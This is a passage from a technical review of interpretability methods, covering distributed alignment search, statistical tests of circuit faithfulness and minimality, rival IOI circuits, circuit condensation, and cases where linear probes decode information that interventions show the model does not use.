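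The two groups disagree less about this MLP than they seem to. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. They found that IIA in the residual stream rose from about 11% before layer 8 to about 70% after it. In the output of the layer's attention block, it was about 48%. No single head in the layer scored above zero, and the two that Wang and colleagues had identified there scored below 20% together, so the signal seems to depend on many heads.

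Makelov and colleagues report similar effects when they changed facts that a model recalls, such as the city where a landmark stands. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction in these tests was trained on a single pair of facts, and that the implied algorithm just returned the source's answer. Such a direction could fit its pair without representing anything general. This criticism doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

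### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally uses a linear map. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without that limit, and proved that almost any algorithm can then appear to match almost any network. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- each layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output
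- the network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps
- the network solves the task.

The first two assumptions mean that each activation comes from only one input. A flexible enough map can therefore recover the inputs from the swapped values, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and produce an activation that makes the later layers output that answer. This is the interventional equivalent of a probe learning a lookup table.

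The experiments also covered networks that could not do the task, which the proof did not. In one task, a network had to decide whether the vectors in two pairs were either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the IIA in a trained three-layer network fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With a non-linear map, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in an untrained network.

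For IOI, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed variable was whether the second sentence repeats the first name or the second. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA in untrained models of every size, even though these models had learned nothing about names or sentences. Only the two larger models learned the task. The largest began to learn it around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map had almost perfect IIA throughout training. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

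This comparison favours linear maps but doesn't fully justify them. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn some of the task itself. There is also evidence that networks encode some variables non-linearly. A linear map could miss those variables, while an unrestricted map can succeed whether or not the network uses the variable being tested. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

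Testing on held-out data reduces the problem, because the theorem shows that a suitable map exists but doesn't guarantee that training on a limited sample will find one that generalises. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in IOI, the IIA on the new names was low. Held-out prompts that reused the training names had not revealed this, so it matters which data is held out.

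### Running the swap safely on the agreement circuit

A researcher should start by swapping the circuit's whole output, which can't overfit because it involves no training. If that fails because the output carries several variables, the researcher should next try distributed alignment search (DAS) with a single linear direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend running such searches in the residual stream, since everything that earlier layers contribute at that position must pass through it. If swapping along a direction inside a component flips the verb but swapping the component's whole output does not, the researcher needs further evidence that the network uses that direction.

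The new value should come from a real prompt that resembles the base. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of one attention head lowered this to 82.5%, while using a different number as the input left it at 88.0%. The head apparently helps the model recognise that a number is present, and only the noise disrupted that. Even real values can combine into an activation that no prompt would produce, as (3, 2, 1) shows, so it's worth checking that the result lies within the normal range.

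The held-out test pairs should use new nouns and sentence frames, as a probe's test set should, and include source sentences whose subject and distractor differ in grammatical number.

One control is to run DAS on a copy of the model with random weights. If DAS still finds the subject's number, the result probably comes from the map rather than from anything the model learned. This control is most important when the researcher has trained a map.

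Researchers can also test DAS on a sham variable, the random "red" and "blue" noun labels from the control task for probes. They train DAS to make the model choose "are" when the source's subject is labelled "red". They should then test it on new pairings of the same nouns, because a random label for a new noun can't be predicted. A high IIA would mean that the search can impose an arbitrary rule, and the IIA for the subject's number would have to be much higher to count as evidence.

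## Comparing the circuit with random and rival circuits

A circuit can score well on faithfulness even when some random circuits of the same size score just as well. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a network with 16 attention heads that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in a particle accelerator. With only the six heads of the proposed circuit switched on, the network reached an AUROC of 0.953. The average for 200 random sets of six heads was 0.869, but eight of those sets did at least as well as the circuit. If the same 4% rate holds across all 8,008 possible sets of six heads, about 320 would do at least as well.

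Comparing a candidate circuit with random ones can show that it is better than an arbitrary circuit, but researchers have to search for rivals to find out whether it is the only good one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more broadly for testing interpretability findings against explicit alternatives. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in brain scans of a dead salmon. The paper says interpretability has similar artefacts, because even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

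### Five statistical tests

Shi and colleagues turn the comparison into five statistical tests. In each, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis if there would be less than a 5% chance under it of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

M is the network, C is the candidate circuit, M − C is the network with the circuit removed, and R is a random circuit. As before, s is the score on a prompt. D is the average squared difference between a circuit's score and the full network's score, so a lower D means a more faithful circuit. δ(e) is the average change in a circuit's score, up or down, when edge e is removed.

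| Test | Null hypothesis in words | In symbols | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Circuit and network are about equally likely to outscore each other | P(s(C) > s(M)) is within ε of ½ | Don't reject |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the network's score is unrelated to its original score | s(M − C) is independent of s(M) | Don't reject |
| Minimality | Edge e matters more than most irrelevant edges r | P(δ(e) > δ(r)) > q | Don't reject, for any e |
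| Sufficiency | The circuit is not reliably more faithful than random ones | P(D(C) < D(R)) < q | Reject |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit is not reliably worse than removing a random one | P(D(M − C) > D(M − R)) ≤ q | Reject |

Equivalence, independence and minimality are strict tests because they check for the properties of an ideal circuit. However, a circuit passes each test if the null hypothesis is not rejected, so it can pass simply because there are too few data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often this happens.

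The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the network but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the network on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass. It therefore helps to read the result alongside an ordinary faithfulness score.

The minimality test requires irrelevant edges for comparison, but nobody knows in advance which of the circuit's edges are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path to the circuit, assume that it contributes nothing, and measure δ(r), the effect of removing one of the new edges. They repeat this to get a distribution of δ(r). Because testing every edge raises the chance of a false alarm, they divide the 5% significance level by the number of edges.

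The tests for sufficiency and partial necessity are more flexible, because the researcher chooses the random circuits and the quantile q. Shi and colleagues use 100 random circuits and q = 0.9. If a candidate's true chance of beating a random circuit were exactly 0.9, it would beat 95 or more of the 100 about 5.8% of the time, and 96 or more about 2.4% of the time. The candidate must therefore beat at least 96 to keep this probability below 5%.

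Requiring at least 96 wins against 100 random circuits is demanding, because a circuit whose true chance of winning is 0.95 would reach that number only about 44% of the time. Sampling more random circuits would make the test more likely to detect such a circuit.

### How six published circuits did

Shi and colleagues tested two synthetic circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The synthetic ones come from known programs compiled into a transformer, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the proportion of "x" tokens. The results of the strict tests were as follows:

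| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A tick in the published table means a pass, according to the text. The caption instead defines it as a rejected null hypothesis, which in these tests would be a failure. The docstring circuit's one pass is also in doubt. According to an appendix, only the induction and synthetic circuits are minimal, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges can be distinguished from irrelevant ones.

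None of the four discovered circuits came close to passing the equivalence test. To pass with ε = 0.1, a circuit had to outscore the network on 40% to 60% of prompts. The IOI circuit did so on 24%, the docstring circuit on 10%, greater-than on 7% and induction on 3%. The induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because its dataset had only 40 text sequences. The measured dependence was 0.001 for both induction and IOI, but only the IOI result was statistically significant.

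Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit, starting with those that mattered least. Consistent with the failures on minimality, they could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's without making either less faithful. The IOI circuit's faithfulness did not fall steadily as they removed more edges, probably because some of its heads make the right answer less likely.

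All four discovered circuits were much more faithful than random circuits. To build a random circuit, Shi and colleagues added random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

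A random circuit that large may contain the whole candidate, in which case it should perform about as well. If the candidate is the only way to perform the task, a random circuit should perform as well only when it contains the candidate. At each size, Shi and colleagues compared the probability that a random circuit contains the candidate with the probability that it performs as well. The two probabilities agreed more closely for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit.

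### Removing the circuit and removing everything

In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit no longer passed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit changed the score more than removing the entire network when the replacement values came from an altered prompt, but not with zero ablation. This is probably because giving every edge its value from the altered prompt produces the intact network's normal output for that prompt. On an IOI prompt with three unrelated names, nothing makes "Mary" a more likely answer than "John", so the score should be near zero.

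Removing only the circuit replaces its activations with those from the altered prompt, while the rest of the network still responds to the original prompt and may favour "John". Suppose the network scores 3.5 on the original prompt, 0 on the altered prompt, and −1 with only the circuit removed. The squared difference from the original score is then 12.25 for removing everything and 20.25 for removing the circuit. The second figure is larger because the remaining components push towards the wrong answer, not because more information is lost. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by, especially when the replacement values come from an altered prompt.

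### Circuits for other tasks as rivals

A circuit can beat even a properly matched random control just because it contains components that matter for almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compared each circuit with circuits for other tasks. They studied six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance, using the gradient method EAP-IG or the related method RelP. A task's circuit contained the components selected for at least half of its examples.

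The random control came from outside the circuit and had the same number of attention heads and the same number of MLPs. Matching the types matters because MLPs made up about 4% of the components in one Llama model but up to 41% of a circuit. A random control matched only for size would have consisted almost entirely of heads. For most tasks, zeroing the circuit did more harm than zeroing this control.

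However, zeroing a different task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much. With EAP-IG, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the other tasks' circuits did on average. With RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. The different tasks' circuits consisted mostly of the same MLPs.

Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks, but only 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. The choice of search method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

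Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, since removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons in them varied from one example to the next. Those selected for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

For the agreement circuit, a researcher could remove an IOI circuit of similar size and composition and test how well the model chooses between "is" and "are". If performance drops as much as it does when the agreement circuit is removed, the agreement circuit is important but not specific to agreement.

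### Counting every explanation in a tiny network

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit as a separate network and found 85 that got every answer right.

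They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning logic gates, such as AND and OR, to its neurons. An interpretation counted as valid if the neurons' activations could be divided into zeros and ones that matched the gates. The average circuit had about 536 valid interpretations, making 45,543 in all.

Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not single out one explanation either. XOR can be computed as "A or B, and not both", or as "A but not B, or B but not A", and these algorithms need different intermediate variables. Méloux and colleagues looked for ways to map those variables onto parts of the network so that swapping their values between inputs always gave the answer the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

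The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

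These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, apart from the noise added to them, so it is easy for a circuit to get every answer right. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by an edge that does nothing. The two algorithms are stronger evidence of disagreement, because they are different accounts of what the network computes and both passed the same causal test.

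### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

No one can list every circuit in GPT-2 small, but search methods already give different answers about its IOI circuit. Seth and colleagues compared three gradient methods that all scored 100% in a patching test. One method found 67% of the heads Wang and colleagues had identified, while the other two found 60%. But when Seth and colleagues zeroed everything outside each circuit, the first method's circuit scored only 0.22 for faithfulness, against 0.88 and 0.70 for the others. A researcher therefore can't use faithfulness alone to tell whether a circuit matches the published one.

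Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for rival circuits. Their method trains a mask that keeps or removes each edge, and it rewards circuits that are accurate and small and that leave the remaining edges unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. For IOI in GPT-2, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with only 96 in common. Each circuit scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every test prompt when all edges outside it were zeroed.

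The penalty wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. In 20 searches without it, which differed only in their random starting points, just 20 of the 6,560 edges used appeared in every circuit. With the penalty, 11 of 7,382 did. The pattern was similar for eight other sets of prompts, most of them tests of grammar.

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the two circuits are alternative mechanisms, both active in the intact model, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. The complement of the first circuit contains 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, yet the complement was right on only 46% of prompts. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the extra edges in the complement interfere. In both cases, the second circuit does not simply keep working when the first is removed.

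Zero ablation may also make a subgraph solve the task in a way the intact model does not. Chen, Jin and colleagues intersected many IOI circuits and obtained one with three edges, which was right on 86.7% of prompts. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), then to the output. That head is one of the Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. The three-edge circuit removes the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head may attend to every position equally. It would then lower the logit of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice, and the circuit would give the right answer without first finding the repeated name.

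A stricter definition of the behaviour narrows the choice of circuits somewhat. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran another search method with two objectives. When circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.06. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token, the lowest overlap was 0.34. For the docstring task, it rose from 0.11 to 0.34.

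### Seventy-five circuits for one task

If two searches return different circuits, the model might be using different mechanisms, or the searches might have found different edges that work equally well. To distinguish these possibilities, Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on their copying task three times, with fresh samples each time, for every pairing of the five Pythia models with the five sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits. Four of the prompt sets ranged from rarer to more common words, and the fifth was mixed.

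Each of the 75 circuits was more accurate than 100 random sets with the same number of edges. This baseline is weaker than the one Shi and colleagues use, because randomly chosen edges need not form a path from input to output.

A researcher who compared only the circuits' edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. The circuits for rarer words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits for the same set of prompts overlapped slightly more than circuits for different sets (0.385 versus 0.366 in Pythia-1.4B, for example).

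To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five sets of prompts shared. They added the edges found for one set only, and measured how much accuracy improved on that set and on the others. They define

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other sets) / (gain on the edges' own set)

If the edges were specialised, the transfer efficiency would be near zero. In Pythia-1.4B, the gains were 73.3 and 75.6 percentage points, a transfer efficiency of 97%. In the other models it was between 81% and 96%. The edges helped with copying in general, and it made little difference which set ACDC found them on.

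Repeated searches on the same set of prompts also selected different edges. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches. But when Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the data from another search, average accuracy stayed within 2% of its original value in every model. The edges selected for at least three of the five prompt sets also recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the edges selected for all five lacked, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unstable.

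Makou and colleagues also built a case with a real difference, because a test that never detects one would have given the same results. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model had to find the earlier occurrence of the prompt's final token and copy the token that followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads from the later layers impaired copying but not recall from the table, while removing the MLPs impaired recall but not copying.

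The circuits from those six models behaved quite differently from the ones for rare and common words:

| Comparison in the two-rule models | Overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches for the same rule | 0.789 | 99.9% of accuracy kept |
| Searches for different rules | 0.211 | Efficiency of −5.6% |

Circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 0.141 by chance. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the transfer test can detect separate mechanisms. But these toy models were built with a sharp division, and the test could miss a subtler one. In the copying experiment, it could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The test also treats an edge as the same at every token position, so it can't detect mechanisms that use the same edges at different positions.

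Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, using rarer and more common nouns. The circuits again differed, but edges found for one set of nouns helped with the other sets 94% to 99% as much. The edges selected for at least three of the five sets were almost exactly as accurate as whole circuits. Only Pythia-410M showed a statistically significant advantage, of only 1.9 percentage points, for the nouns on which a circuit was found.

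### Shrinking a circuit until every subset can be tested

A circuit with 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets, so nobody can check them all for a smaller circuit that works. A circuit with 13 edges has only 8,192. Senthil Kumar makes such checks possible by retraining the model to use fewer edges, a method he calls circuit condensation:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated importance.
2. Cut the weakest 30%, replacing their values with values from an altered prompt.
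3. Train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, so that the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original model's output.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and general language prediction does not become much worse. Otherwise restore the previous state and try a smaller cut.

He applied this to IOI, agreement, induction and docstring completion in eight models of up to 4 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. In 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the original model. On average it was about eight times smaller.

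Removing the condensed circuits hurt performance far more than removing random edges. For agreement, median accuracy fell from 74% to 22% without the circuit, and to 62% without the same number of random edges. Senthil Kumar also built a close rival to each circuit by replacing the heads that feed the output with other heads from the same layers. Of the 32 rivals, 30 did no better than chance.

Nineteen of the circuits had few enough edges to test every subset, which took 5,952 tests. Eleven were minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of their edges kept accuracy within the limit. Seven of the other eight had one to three unnecessary edges, and the last had 12 edges when three were enough.

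He also removed each pair of edges in 48 circuits and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. In every circuit, the joint effect differed from the sum for at least one pair, as it does in an OR or AND gate. Adding up the importance of single edges can therefore give the wrong total, even in a three-edge circuit.

Exact minimality rules out a smaller circuit inside the one tested, but not a smaller or equally small one elsewhere in the network. Hadad and colleagues also distinguish a circuit that can't be reduced from the smallest circuit of all. They search for the smallest using blocking sets, which are groups of components such that every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each group. If heads A and B form an OR gate, {A, B} is a blocking set. Either head satisfies it, so there can be more than one smallest circuit.

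The larger limitation is that condensation changes the model, so a three-edge circuit may be sufficient after retraining although it was not sufficient before. There is some evidence that the retrained model still resembles the original. Through the condensed circuit, it gave the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and EAP-IG had already ranked the circuit's edges highly in the original. But in the IOI swap, the condensed circuit followed the prediction much more often than the original model did, so the internal steps may have changed. The exhaustive tests are therefore evidence about the retrained model. To apply them to the original, a researcher would have to show separately that the same edges have the same function there.

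### What "the circuit" can mean

When several circuits qualify, "the circuit for agreement" can mean at least three things. It can mean one subgraph that is enough to produce the behaviour, which is all that a single search and a good faithfulness score establish. It can mean the edges that keep appearing across repeated searches. Or it can mean the mechanism that the intact network relies on. Most readers will assume this last meaning, which is the hardest to show.

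The weakest meaning is sometimes enough. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour may not need a unique explanation. Explaining how the model works requires a unique explanation, or at least knowing what the rival explanations have in common.

Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for finding different circuits: the search is unstable, several subgraphs describe the same computation equally well, or the network has several independent routes to the answer. Their results are direct evidence for the first two and are compatible with the third.

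Repeating the extraction helps mainly because the search is unstable. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search on at least three fresh samples, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most of the searches select. For grammatical agreement tasks, the samples should also use different nouns. Chen, Jin and colleagues got different IOI circuits by changing only the order in which the search visits the heads, which suggests varying that order and the random seed too.

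A transfer test shows whether the remaining differences matter. The researcher runs each circuit on the prompts used to find the others. If accuracy does not drop, the different edges are not evidence of different mechanisms. If a circuit found on prompts with one distractor fails on prompts with two, it may work differently from the circuit found on two-distractor prompts, or it may be incomplete. The researcher can distinguish these cases by adding the edges found only in the two-distractor circuit and checking which prompts they improve accuracy on.

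Interventions on two circuits can show whether the intact network uses both at once, which neither procedure can show. If two agreement circuits share few edges and both pass the transfer test, the researcher can swap a plural value into each circuit separately and then into both together. If the network combines the two signals, each swap alone should move the score part of the way towards "are", and the double swap should move it further. If one circuit's swap has the full effect and the other's has none, the intact network uses only the first circuit's signal, even though either circuit can do the task alone.

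## When the probe and the intervention disagree

Suppose a probe on the agreement circuit's output predicts with 94% accuracy whether the subject is singular or plural, but swapping singular and plural along the probe's direction changes the verb on only 6% of prompts. The network may not use the information, the probe may have found the wrong direction, or another component may have compensated for the swap. Conversely, intervening at a site sometimes changes the answer even though a probe there predicts very little.

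### Information that is present but seems to do nothing

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed early on that networks encode properties their task doesn't require. It compared models trained on data where a linguistic property (tense, subject number or object number) was necessary for the task with models trained on data where it wasn't. Probes detected the property about equally well in both kinds of model. This was true even when the models learned their word embeddings from scratch, so pretrained embeddings can't be the whole explanation.

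Later studies intervene on the parts of a trained model that a probe depends on. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) for a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer deceptively, and the model replied "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 98%.

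To find out what the probe relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + …

Each dictionary entry is a feature, with a fixed direction d and a strength f that depends on the input. Tiwari and colleagues ranked 16,384 features in two ways. The first ranking used the size of w · d, where w is the probe's weight vector, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The second used the gradient of the model's answer (the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False") with respect to f. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

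They then removed features by subtracting f × d from the residual stream. Removing between 16 and 54 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed. Removing the shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers, and removing the probe-only ones flipped 8.5%.

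Sets of exactly 16 features, averaged over five random seeds, allow a closer comparison:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in the top row by how strongly each was active as well as how closely it lined up with the probe. Removing the probe's whole direction had a similar effect, flipping 18.1% of answers. The model therefore does use the direction that the probe found, but it would be a mistake to pick out the responsible features from the probe's weights alone.

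The flips are also somewhat ambiguous. In one run, 86 of the 90 flipped answers went from "True" to "False". Subtracting a feature completely is a form of zero ablation, so it removes the feature's average contribution as well as the part that varies between statements. Losing a constant push towards "True" could produce the same pattern. Swapping the features' values between true and false statements would test whether the truth of the statement matters.

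### When the choice of features builds in the result

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report a much clearer separation. They trained probes on Gemma-2-2B for toxicity, positive sentiment, multi-step reasoning and truthfulness. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and, separately, which contributed to the next token's logit. The features came from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs MLP outputs.

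They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two sets, or in both:

| Concept | Probe's score before | Score without probe-only features | Next token changed: probe-only | Next token changed: token-only | Next token changed: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | 92% | 17% |
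| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 100% | 67% |

Removing the token-only features changed the probe's score by less than one point for every concept.

Much of this follows from how Palit and colleagues selected the features. For each target, the token or the probe, they kept the features that account for 80% of the traced effect. A token-only feature is therefore one that tracing had already identified as important for the token but not for the probe. Tracing relies on a linear approximation and could have failed, so the ablations are useful confirmation that it works. They are weaker evidence that the model keeps its concepts separate from its choice of words. Palit and colleagues also ran no control with random features. The token-only sets contained roughly 300 to 540 features, so ablating them may have changed some tokens by damaging the model generally.

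Tiwari and colleagues' selection of features did less to determine the result of their experiment. They chose the shared features partly for their high gradients, but the features with the highest gradients flipped few answers by themselves.

In Palit and colleagues' sets, 46% to 60% of the features behind the probe's score were also behind the next token, depending on the concept. This overlap is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the two processes use non-overlapping circuits.

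The choice of behaviour also limits what a 0% result can show. The next word after a toxic sentence may be the same whether or not the model has detected the toxicity. A better test would use a behaviour that should depend on toxicity, such as the answer to "Is this message offensive?" Finding no changes in 50 prompts per concept is also compatible with a true rate of change of almost 6%.

Truthfulness fits the claimed separation least well. Removing the probe-only features lowered the probe's score by only 29% and changed a quarter of the tokens, while removing the shared features lowered the score by 93% and changed two thirds. These results and the 18.1% of answers that flipped in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct suggest that models use some of the information that truth probes detect. The same test in Llama-3.2-1B provides little evidence about truthfulness, because the probe was only 55.2% accurate.

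### How a probe can decode well and point the wrong way

The method used to fit a probe can also cause a disagreement. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared linear regression without a penalty, ridge regression, and DAS, which learns a direction from the results of swaps. They used two models:

- **Llama-2-7B** completed prompts such as "[name] was born in 19". The probes predicted the person's birth year from the residual stream at the end of the name, using 8,000 prompts. Earlier work had already found a direction that changes the model's answer, so if a probe's direction failed, the probe was probably at fault.
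- **A small transformer** predicted symbols generated by a process with three hidden states. The probes predicted how likely each state was, given the symbols so far. The exact probabilities are known, and the data included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols.

The table shows mean squared errors on the data used to fit the probes. Intervention error measures how far the model's output was from the output it should have given after the change.

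| Model | Method | Decoding error | Intervention error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | No penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.002 |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.002 |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 |

In both models, the probe without a penalty decoded best, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect on the output. The error of 13.7 for Llama is the same as with no intervention. Even the better directions gave only partial control. Ridge regression reduced the typical (root mean square) error in the predicted decade from 3.7 decades to 2.7.

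The reason is visible in the formula for the probe's weights. Emneby and colleagues describe the activations by their principal components, which are directions along which the activations vary without being correlated with one another. The regression then splits into a separate problem for each component. Let z(j) be the activation's coordinate along one component on prompt j, and f(j) the target, both with their averages subtracted. Ridge regression chooses the weight w that minimises

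Σ (w z(j) − f(j))² + λw², with the sum over the n prompts

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w (Σ z(j)² + λ) = Σ z(j) f(j)

Dividing both sides by n turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the component and the target, and σ² is the component's variance. Without a penalty, w is simply cov/σ².

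A component that has nothing to do with the target should have a covariance of zero, but in a finite sample it will have a small one by chance. Its typical size is σ × σ(f)/√n, where σ(f) is the target's standard deviation. Dividing by σ² gives a typical weight, without a penalty, of

σ(f) / (σ√n)

The weight therefore grows as the component's own variation shrinks. Take n = 8,000 and a target with a standard deviation of 1, and compare an irrelevant component with one that has a correlation of 0.5 with the target:

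| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.01 | 0.0001, by chance | 1.1 | 0.0001 |
| Relevant | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Without a penalty, the irrelevant component gets more than four times the weight of the relevant one. The probe still predicts well because the irrelevant component barely varies. It adds only about 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.011 of variation to the prediction, while the relevant one adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

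An intervention is affected much more because it depends on the direction of the weights. If the activations had only these two components, about 95% of the squared weight would lie on the irrelevant one. A swap along the probe's direction would move the relevant component by about 5% of the difference between the two prompts. With the penalty, the swap would move it by almost the full difference.

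In Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero, as one would expect from noise. Emneby and colleagues also used DAS to search the 100 components with the largest weights in the probe without a penalty, and found no direction that changed the model's answer.

### What a penalty can and cannot fix

In Llama, an ordinary test on held-out data would have revealed the problem. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on 80% of the prompts, the error of the probe without a penalty rose from 0.05 on those prompts to 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's error barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. The ridge probe was therefore more accurate on new people, and it was also a better guide to an intervention.

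In the small transformer, the probe without a penalty had an error of 0.0004 on held-out sequences, compared with 0.005 for ridge, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect on the output. On the full data, 91.5% of its squared weight was on one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Emneby and colleagues leave open why this component is correlated with the target, though rounding error is a plausible cause at that scale. The result shows that a probe can predict well on new data without finding a direction that affects the output, but it isn't strong evidence that the network stores information it doesn't use.

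They recommend trying a range of penalties and choosing the one whose direction works best in interventions. Since this uses interventions to choose the probe, the final test should use different prompts from those used to choose it. A larger penalty is not always better, because in Llama the directions became less effective again once the penalty was too large.

The derivation covers regression on a numerical target, whereas the agreement probe predicts a binary label, usually by logistic regression. The choice of penalty matters for logistic regression too. Tiwari and colleagues found that logistic probes for truth had a training accuracy of at least 98% at every penalty they tried. But the 30 features with the largest weights overlapped very little between the probe with no penalty and the probe with the strongest penalty (Jaccard index 0.07). They left logistic probes out of their main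 experiments because the features such a probe relies on depended on an arbitrary setting.

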